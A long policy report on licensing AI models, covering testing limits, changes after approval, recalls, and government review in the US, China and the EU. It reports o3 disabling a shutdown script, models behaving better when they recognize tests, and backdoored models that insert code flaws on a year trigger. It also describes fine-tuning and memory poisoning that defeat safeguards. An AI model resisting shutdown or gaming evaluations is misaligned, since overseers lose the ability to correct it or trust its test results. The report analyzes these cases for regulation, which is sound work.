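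Carpenter and Ezell distinguish between two kinds of ignorance about AI. Officials may be able to list the possible harms but not assign probabilities to them, a situation the economist Frank Knight described in 1921. Or they may be unable even to list the harms, because more capable models can create dangers nobody has thought of. In either case, a regulator cannot simply compare expected benefits with expected harms, as it might for a drug.

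Developers often look for unknown problems by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators use to see whether a bank would survive a recession. Such tests cover only the scenarios that people imagine. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US officials ran stress tests on the housing finance system but did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

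Banning everything that testers can imagine going wrong would also be a mistake. Carpenter and Ezell warn that being able to describe the end of the world does not justify the strictest possible rule. A realistic scenario must include how people would respond, for instance by shutting down a data center or patching the software under attack.

### Models that recognize a test

A test can also fail because the system behaves differently during it. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road, and the company admitted the scheme in 2015.

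Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that training might unintentionally teach an advanced model to behave well only in tests. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that such hidden behavior is possible by deliberately training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 would have missed the flaws, and standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

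Models that nobody trained to deceive may also behave better when they recognize a test. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model had often said during safety tests that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests. This suggests that its good results came partly from recognizing that it was being tested, though the effect was modest.

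The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder. More models could tell a test from real use or exploit loopholes in the scoring, so dangerous abilities might go undetected. The report also described a wider gap between models' performance in tests and in practice.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest combining red teaming with tests in realistic environments and with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers may be able to use interpretability to detect that a model has recognized a test, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they cannot yet examine a large model's internal workings thoroughly enough to rule out every hidden behavior.

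### The case for testing anyway

Tests are still useful for licensing, because showing that a model can do something dangerous is much easier than showing that it never will. If a model breaks into a well-protected network once, testers know it has the ability without running 30 million trials. Developers got this kind of evidence when models escaped from closed test environments and hacked outside platforms, although a safer test would have contained them.

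Tests can sometimes support approval as well. If experts give a model good tools, fine-tune it for hacking and still cannot get it to complete the early steps of an attack, it probably cannot carry out the whole attack. This is much stronger evidence than finding no problems with ordinary prompts, because the testers are trying to make the model succeed. They could still be wrong if they overlooked a technique or the model deliberately performed badly.

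This argument weakens as models improve. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because, after testing, it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a biological or similar weapon. The company considered this enough reason to act, although the tests had not shown that the danger was real. A regulator could likewise require stronger protections when a developer can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

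Officials would then have to test the protections. They could measure how long skilled attackers need to get past the safeguards, rather than estimate a failure rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Experts needed about 10 minutes to find an attack that worked across many harmful biological requests on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. A regulator could set a minimum time for this kind of test, but the result would apply only to the methods the attackers had tried, and someone outside might find a faster one soon after the regulator granted the license.

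## Systems that change after approval or cannot be recalled

Even an accurate safety test describes only the version tested. An AI developer, its customers and strangers can alter a system after a regulator approves it. The regulator then has to decide which changes need a new review. It also needs a way to withdraw a system that turns out to be dangerous, but some AI systems cannot be withdrawn.

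### How AI systems change after release

Many companies offer hosted models, which run on servers the developer controls while customers send requests over the internet. Other developers let people download the weights. The table lists the main ways both kinds of system change.

| Change | Who makes it | What a regulator could see |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a hosted model | The developer | Whatever the developer has to report |
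| Fine-tuning | The developer, a customer, or anyone who has the weights | The developer's records if its own service did the work, otherwise nothing |
| New scaffolding or tools | Usually the company that builds the finished product | The product, but rarely the code behind it |
| Memory | The system itself, as people use it | Stored notes, if the operator keeps them and may share them |
| Contact with other agents | Nobody in particular | Each company's part of the exchange |

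Updates can make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, its chatbot, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. The June version rarely called any number prime, so the update may have changed the model's default answer more than its ability.

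Fine-tuning can remove safeguards for even less than the $200 the MIT researchers spent. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for under 20 cents. The share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo instead on a popular set of harmless examples raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8%, so a customer may weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to.

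New scaffolding can greatly increase what a model can do without changing its weights. In 2024, researchers at Princeton tested GPT-4 Turbo on real software bugs. It fixed 1.3% of them when it received some relevant files and had to answer at once, and 12.5% when the researchers' program, SWE-agent, let it search the code, edit files and run tests.

Memory changes a system even when nobody decides to change it. In a 2023 experiment called Reflexion, an agent wrote notes on its failed attempts at household tasks in a text game and read them before trying again. After 12 rounds it had completed 130 of 134 tasks, about 22 percentage points more than a similar agent without notes. Attackers can also change a system through its memory. In 2024, Zhaorun Chen and colleagues planted malicious records in the memories of several agents. The records made up less than 0.1% of each memory, but the attack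 worked more than 80% of the time and hardly affected the agents' ordinary performance.

Several agents can also achieve more together than one alone. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a team of Claude agents scored 90% higher than a single agent on its internal test of research tasks. Anthropic designed that team, and there is much less evidence about what happens when agents from different companies interact by chance. Such interactions can go badly, as they did among automated traders in the 2010 flash crash.

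Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed many such improvements in 2023. They estimated that most raised test scores more than using five times as much training compute would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. Current models already include some of these techniques, so the remaining gains may be smaller. But a regulator cannot assume that a cheap change will have only a minor effect.

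Frequent changes also make evidence harder to combine. Carpenter and Ezell point out that officials who learn of a new danger in one AI system have to work out which other systems share it. In one of their scenarios, a regulator sees every test of the original model but never sees the modified one.

### The EU's test for a new model

The EU's one-third rule determines when a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. At the chip prices used earlier, that much compute would cost about $4.6 million and $46,000, respectively.

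The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the compute threshold, according to its *General FAQ*. A company whose fine-tuning exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The rule misses fine-tuning that uses little compute, as well as new scaffolding and memory, which require no training.

According to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission judges case by case. A small but dangerous modification could therefore count as significant in principle, but the Commission would first have to find out about it.

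The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that anything the developer builds on the same large pretraining run belongs to the same model's lifecycle, so a company could add months of reinforcement learning without legally creating a new model. The developer must keep its documentation up to date and meet its other duties for later versions, but no particular gain in ability requires it to start again.

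The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act. The duties themselves have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, such as software that helps decide whom to hire, unless the provider planned the change and described it in the original assessment. The EU has postponed its main requirements for these systems, so this approach is still untried there. American regulators already use a similar approach for medical devices.

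### Medical devices and planned changes

Most medical devices that need the FDA's permission reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, a procedure Congress created in 1976. The manufacturer shows, often without a clinical trial, that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The older device may have been cleared in the same way, so a long series of small differences can lead to a product unlike anything doctors have tested in patients.

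The FDA cleared an artificial hip with a metal ball and a metal socket, made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, without a clinical trial. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh and colleagues traced the design back through dozens of earlier devices spanning more than five decades. DePuy had recalled its metal hips in 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. The recall could not remove the hips already implanted in about 93,000 people.

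A manufacturer that alters a cleared device must apply again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer decides this itself and keeps a record that inspectors can read later. These rules are still in force, and most medical devices that use AI have gone through clearance.

Requiring new applications for changes suits AI poorly because its makers often want to retrain it. In December 2024 the FDA finalized guidance on predetermined change control plans. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that a manufacturer can get such a plan approved along with the device and then make the listed changes without a new application. The current version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that each plan describe the changes, explain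 how the company will develop and test them, and assess their effects.

Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes in brain scans. The company's plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the updated software still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If an update finds only 93%, the company cannot release it under the plan. The company would need to submit a new application to use the software for detecting tumors.

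The method works because the software has one job and the company knows roughly what will change. A developer of general-purpose AI often wants an update to add abilities that nobody can list beforehand. A plan could instead limit test results, for example by allowing any update that stays below a certain score on tests of hacking and biological knowledge. If the tests were good, this would cover the developer's own updates, but not changes made by customers who add tools or outsiders who fine-tune the weights.

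### The 737 MAX

A company that judges the importance of its own changes may have a strong reason to call them minor. The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it applied to amend that certificate rather than obtain a new one. The FAA's rule for changed products generally required the parts affected by a change to meet current standards but let other parts meet older ones. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017.

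The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which altered its handling when the nose was very high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. In the original design, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights in 2016, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at low speeds. MCAS relied on a single sensor.

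Airlines did not want to pay for simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed any. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA's training requirements group about the expansion of MCAS. Airline pilots' manuals did not explain the system. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

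An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that officials had looked too much at individual changes and too little at their combined effect on the aircraft and its crew. A 2020 law required the FAA to revise its approval process so that officials consider the whole aircraft. Manufacturers can still amend old certificates, which is sensible when a change is small.

An AI developer would be similarly tempted to call a major update minor if major updates required months of review and minor ones required none. Regulators could reduce this temptation by requiring the developer to repeat the same danger tests after every update, whatever its label. Most software tests can be repeated in hours or days, so this would be far less burdensome than another round of test flights. The tests should cover the complete system, since an update may be harmless until it is combined with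 a tool the product already has.

### Systems that keep learning

Aviation authorities have dealt with learning software mainly by requiring it to stop learning before they approve it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in August 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. A company can record flight data, train a better version of a learned system on the ground and install it, but each new version must go through safety checks. The time these checks take limits how often the company can update the system.

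Nobody can check every version of an AI that keeps learning in flight, because a new one may appear at any moment. Officials would have to judge the learning process instead. In its AI roadmap, which is a strategy and not a binding rule, the FAA considers this a research topic for now and says this kind of AI may need new rules, such as continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same view. Its March 2024 guidance covers only models that are "frozen" when officials approve them. EASA also said it would keep AI out of the most critical functions, where an error could cause a catastrophe, until it had more experience. Both agencies want to start with less dangerous uses.

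Europe is still preparing its rules. EASA proposed its first detailed standards for AI in November 2025 and had not yet responded to public comments by September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also published a draft of broader guidance that includes reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present. Reinforcement learning can take place entirely before approval, so including it does not necessarily mean accepting systems that learn in flight. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

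A rule that only frozen models may be sold would be fairly easy for AI companies to follow, because the weights of most current models stay fixed between updates. But the rule would be less useful for an agent with memory, because its notes may change every day while its weights stay frozen, and the Reflexion experiment shows that notes alone can make a large difference. A regulator could require the operator to limit what the agent stores or to erase its memory regularly, though both would make the agent less useful.

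### Withdrawing drugs and aircraft

If officials cannot foresee every change, they may have to rely on stopping a system after something goes wrong. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the FDA's power to remove a drug from the market makes approval reversible in practice. When Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, pharmacies stopped selling it, patients stopped taking it, and their bodies cleared the drug within days. But the recall could not undo the heart attacks Vioxx had already caused.

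Withdrawal takes longer if the company resists. In October 2020 FDA staff proposed to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, because a large trial had found no benefit. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

Aircraft are easier to stop because airlines know where every one of them is. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, after most other countries had done so. Airlines had 387 of them at the time. Boeing changed the software, and the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

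The recall worked, but the FAA ordered it only after a second crash. After the first, it warned pilots and left the aircraft in service. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that without a correction the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The second crash came three months later. A regulator therefore needs to decide in advance what evidence will trigger a recall, because otherwise it may keep waiting for more evidence.

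### Switching off a hosted model

A hosted model can be the easiest of these products to withdraw. OpenAI began removing the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it and finished in about a day. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on July 1.

Customers may object to losing a model they rely on. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many users complained. Withdrawing a model would be more serious if a hospital or a power company had built its operations around it. Such customers need a fallback, or officials will hesitate to order a shutdown that could endanger people.

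The developer also has to notice the problem. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation officials, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance, misuse and unexpected behavior after deployment. Flattery was easy to notice because millions of people saw it, but if a model helped one customer design a weapon, the only sign might be a few conversations among billions.

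After a developer switches off a model's servers, customers still have the code it wrote, competitors still have the answers they collected for distillation, and thieves still have any weights they stole. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with drugs that fail in trials, which sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will seize and use them. Deleting a withdrawn model's weights would remove the temptation to seize them, but would also prevent researchers from studying what went wrong.

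A model might also interfere with its own shutdown. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 a series of math problems and warned it that a script would shut down its computer before it finished. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 disabled the script, although its instructions said to allow the shutdown. The model had access to that script, whereas a developer can cut off a model's servers from outside, but this would not be enough if the model had copied itself elsewhere.

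### Recalling downloaded weights

Nobody can reliably recall a model's weights once the public has them. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already made copies, which they continued to share and modify.

A government could still order large websites to delete a dangerous open-weight model and forbid companies to use it. Like a ban on Chinese models, this would work much better against businesses than against criminals. The developer can publish a safer version, but it cannot fix existing copies, and nobody has to install the new one.

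In an interview with Tech Policy Press (2023), Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, argued that this kind of difficulty justifies a slower rollout, in which researchers could have early access and look for problems before the general public received the model. Meta's experience shows that early access must not include the weights unless the developer can trust everyone who gets them.

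### How strict the first decision should be

The value of a recall can be put into the earlier calculation, in which a safe product brings benefits of 100 and a harmful one does 10,000 of damage. Without a recall, approval pays only if the chance of harm is below about 1%. Now suppose officials can always stop a harmful product after it has done a twentieth of the damage, or 500. Approval then pays when

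100 × (1 − *p*) > 500 × *p*,

which is true when *p* is below 100/600, or about 17%.

If a recall works only half the time, the average damage from a harmful product is 5,250 and the limit falls to about 1.9%, which is hardly better than having no recall. A developer that wants a more lenient review should therefore have to prove that its recall works, for instance by shutting the model down in a drill and showing how quickly customers move to their fallback.

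Several kinds of AI system could pass such a test. The developer of a hosted model controls every authorized copy, and the operator of a robotaxi fleet can order its cars off the road. A model that another company runs on its own servers under contract is a harder case, because the developer has to trust that company to delete the weights. Even a perfect shutdown would not prevent a harm that is complete before anyone notices it, such as the release of a virus. Hosted models should therefore be reviewed for such dangers almost as strictly as open ones.

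Publishing a model's weights should require stronger evidence than offering the same model through a hosted service. Waiting may be worthwhile even when the model looks safe enough to publish now. Suppose a harmless model would bring benefits of 100, a harmful one would do 10,000 of damage once published, and the chance of harm is 0.5%. Publishing immediately has an expected value of 49.5 (99.5 in expected benefits minus 50 in expected harm). Hosting the model for a year first would forgo a tenth of the benefits but reveal whether the model is harmful, and officials could stop a harmful one after 500 of damage. This raises the expected value to about 87.

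A year of hosted use might not reveal the danger, because the developer's safeguards would be in place throughout, and people who download the weights can remove them. Testers should therefore remove the safeguards themselves and try to make the model do harm before anyone publishes the weights. They cannot test the model with tools that people will invent later, so a regulator would need to leave a wide safety margin.

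Developers may be able to make some dangerous changes harder. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models on text after filtering out information useful for biological weapons. The models resisted attempts to restore that knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models could still use the information when it was in the prompt, so an agent that can search a library of scientific papers might get around the protection.

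## Government review of AI models in the United States, China and the European Union

No US law requires a company to get permission before releasing an AI model. Even so, in the summer of 2026 federal officials kept two companies' newest models from most customers for two to three weeks. China requires approval for public AI services. The European Union lets companies release general-purpose models without approval but can order the models withdrawn from the market.

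### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

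The US government was largely unprepared, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. CISA, the agency that helps defend critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model weeks later.

Some officials wanted something close to drug approval for AI models. According to Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of an order requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release. The White House then softened its position.

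On June 2, President Trump signed a much milder order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the NSA tests models for hacking ability, and its director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

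The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. But this limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, such as export laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and provided no new money. Agencies had until August 1 to work out the details.

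### The June 12 letter

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license before any foreign person could use either model. US export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

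Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models. The administration says Anthropic failed to take the problem seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

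Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to every company, none could release a frontier model, because every known safeguard has weaknesses. The UK government's AI Security Institute has got past the safeguards of every system it tested, which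 supports Anthropic's claim about safeguards.

Anthropic then ran its own tests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, could find the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5. If so, switching off Fable 5 denied attackers very little. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government has published no evaluation that could be used to check the company's claims. Officials could also reasonably have worried that a minor bypass was a sign of a worse one to come, since Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards.

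### How the controls ended

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. According to Bove, the list had over 100 organizations, including federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The department lifted all the controls on June 30, and both models were available again the next day.

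By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for testing. Officials thus got much of what a licensing law might require, but from only one company.

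### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected to making this process permanent, arguing that it would keep the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks.

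CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9, 13 days after the limited release. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company permission to proceed, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that companies decide for themselves when to release a model.

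The government had not formally ordered OpenAI to wait, but OpenAI had just seen it force a competitor's models off the market. In July, according to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the June order. Officials who can back up a request with such a threat have much of the power of a licensing authority.

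### A review process nobody has published

Agencies finished the framework for these reviews on time but have not published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all. The records include a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a website about AI incidents and lawsuits.

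Keeping the questions secret makes the tests harder to game, but it does not justify hiding everything else. The government could publish which abilities it tests for, who makes the decision, how long a review lasts and how a company can challenge the result. Drug companies know all of this before they apply to the FDA.

Secrecy also favors some developers over others. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big AI companies have read the framework, while officials largely left out open-source developers. A company that knows the rules can prepare for them while training its models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

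### Testing capacity

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). IFP puts CAISI's funds at $15 million, which includes part of a loan, and estimates that the center needs $84 million to do everything the administration has assigned it. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give the center a basis in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

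IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that price, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves nothing for computing. The FDA collects more than $4 million for reviewing a single new drug. Kessler's bureau, which can restrict models but relies on CAISI to assess them, wants to increase its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. That money covers far more than AI, but the department still has much greater resources for enforcing restrictions than for assessing whether a model needs them.

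The center has also been unstable. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since. The administration has renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News reports that some people hope being closer to the president will bring the center more money, while others fear it will adjust its findings to suit the White House or the industry.

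The center has stopped publishing those findings, so outsiders can no longer check them. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the center resume publication (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that publishing the findings also helps other developers of models and tests.

### Keeping up with new models

Companies now release models faster than one team could review them. Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks on November 18, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). If each of the four had a 30-day review, officials would have had an average of

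4 × 30 / 49 ≈ 2.4

If five companies released models as often as Google does, about 12 models would be under review at any time. A technical staff of 28 could assign two or three people to each.

The real number would be lower because the order covers only models above a certain level of hacking ability. Reviews that run in parallel would delay each release by up to 30 days but would not reduce the number of models companies release. For a model that a better one replaces after 10 to 15 months, a 30-day delay is 7% to 10% of its useful life.

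CAISI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that a small staff can review an important model in about two weeks when the developer cooperates. But a regulator is less independent if it needs the developer's experts to explain the results. CAISI may also be unable to keep up this pace when several companies are waiting for reviews.

### Fears of favoritism

Before the June order, Castro warned that mandatory approval would make technical decisions political. He cited Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. He argued that the dispute would have gone very differently if officials could easily have held up the company's other releases. Weeks later, the Commerce Department held up Anthropic releases even though there was no law requiring approval.

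The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the result a disguised licensing system that was worse than a formal one. It complained that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to sell or what made them safe again. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, had already warned that later administrations would use control over releases as a political tool.

Critics on the left reached a similar conclusion. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes hypothetical abuses in which officials give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a model that competes with one from a company the president's family has invested in. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened. The center accepts that another administration might also have restricted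 Anthropic's models. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

It is hard to tell whether officials singled out Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the company's earlier conflict with the government encouraged suspicion that they did, and that the Commerce Department could have addressed this by publicly explaining the threat. OpenAI also faced restrictions, but through a request rather than an order. This difference may reflect favoritism, or only that OpenAI had not yet released its model and agreed to wait.

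Officials also disagreed with each other. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. If a company's release depends on which officials win an internal argument, the company has more reason to lobby them than to improve its safeguards.

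### What would change under a statute

Many of these complaints are about the lack of a law. The Cato Institute opposes drug-style approval for AI, but concedes that a system created by Congress would have to publish its reasons and let companies appeal. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The secrecy and improvisation of June 2026 are therefore weak evidence that a licensing agency with published criteria would behave the same way.

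They are equally weak evidence that such an agency would be fast. Officials finished reviewing GPT-5.6 in 13 days, but they did not have to publish a draft decision, hold a hearing or defend their conclusions on appeal. An agency bound by law might have to do all three, which would take longer.

Under any law, the government would still need expert staff, companies would release models often, and outsiders would find ways around safeguards after approval. Anthropic let US and British government testers examine Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but Amazon's researchers still found a bypass. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate how serious a bypass is, which could help a regulator decide when to order a recall. The rating would depend on how much the bypass adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy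 it is to find and use.

Nobody knows whether the controls prevented an attack. They lasted less than three weeks and concerned only hacking, so they provide little evidence about reviewing models for biological weapons or loss of control. They also applied only to foreigners, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 throughout if Anthropic had been able to check nationality.

### Registration in China

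China has required approval for public generative AI services since August 15, 2023. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every public chatbot. The rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they do not cover internal deployment.

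The company does the assessment itself or hires someone to do it, then applies to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there study the documents and test the service before sending the application to the national office. Chinese officials call the procedure a filing, but it works like a license because the company cannot open the service to the public until they accept the filing. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on August 31, soon after the rules took effect.

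The Chinese criteria are public, unlike the American framework. A technical document from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including content that undermines the socialist system, discrimination and leaks of trade secrets. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions and check the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set that it should answer, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

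These tests show how a chatbot usually answers, which is what a censor most wants to know. They are much less useful for assessing security risk, because a model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, and the questions do not come from a determined attacker. The 2024 document tells companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware and biological weapons, but it sets no test for these risks.

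The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. Products that only connect to a registered model can use a simpler procedure at the CAC's local offices. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, the CAC took action against more than 3,500 products, some of which had never registered. China's experience suggests that a regulator can handle hundreds of applications a year if it publishes fixed tests and makes companies run them. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes much more skill, so an agency doing that could not expect to work as quickly.

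### Assessment and withdrawal in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company can sell a high-risk system, such as hiring software. The company must document how it manages risks, checks its data, tests the system and keeps people in control. It then signs a declaration that the system complies and adds the CE mark that also appears on toys and electrical goods. Companies can do most of these assessments themselves. An independent body is required mainly for certain biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed outside approval.

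The EU has postponed these requirements until December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, they will resemble American self-certification of cars more than the FDA's approval of drugs.

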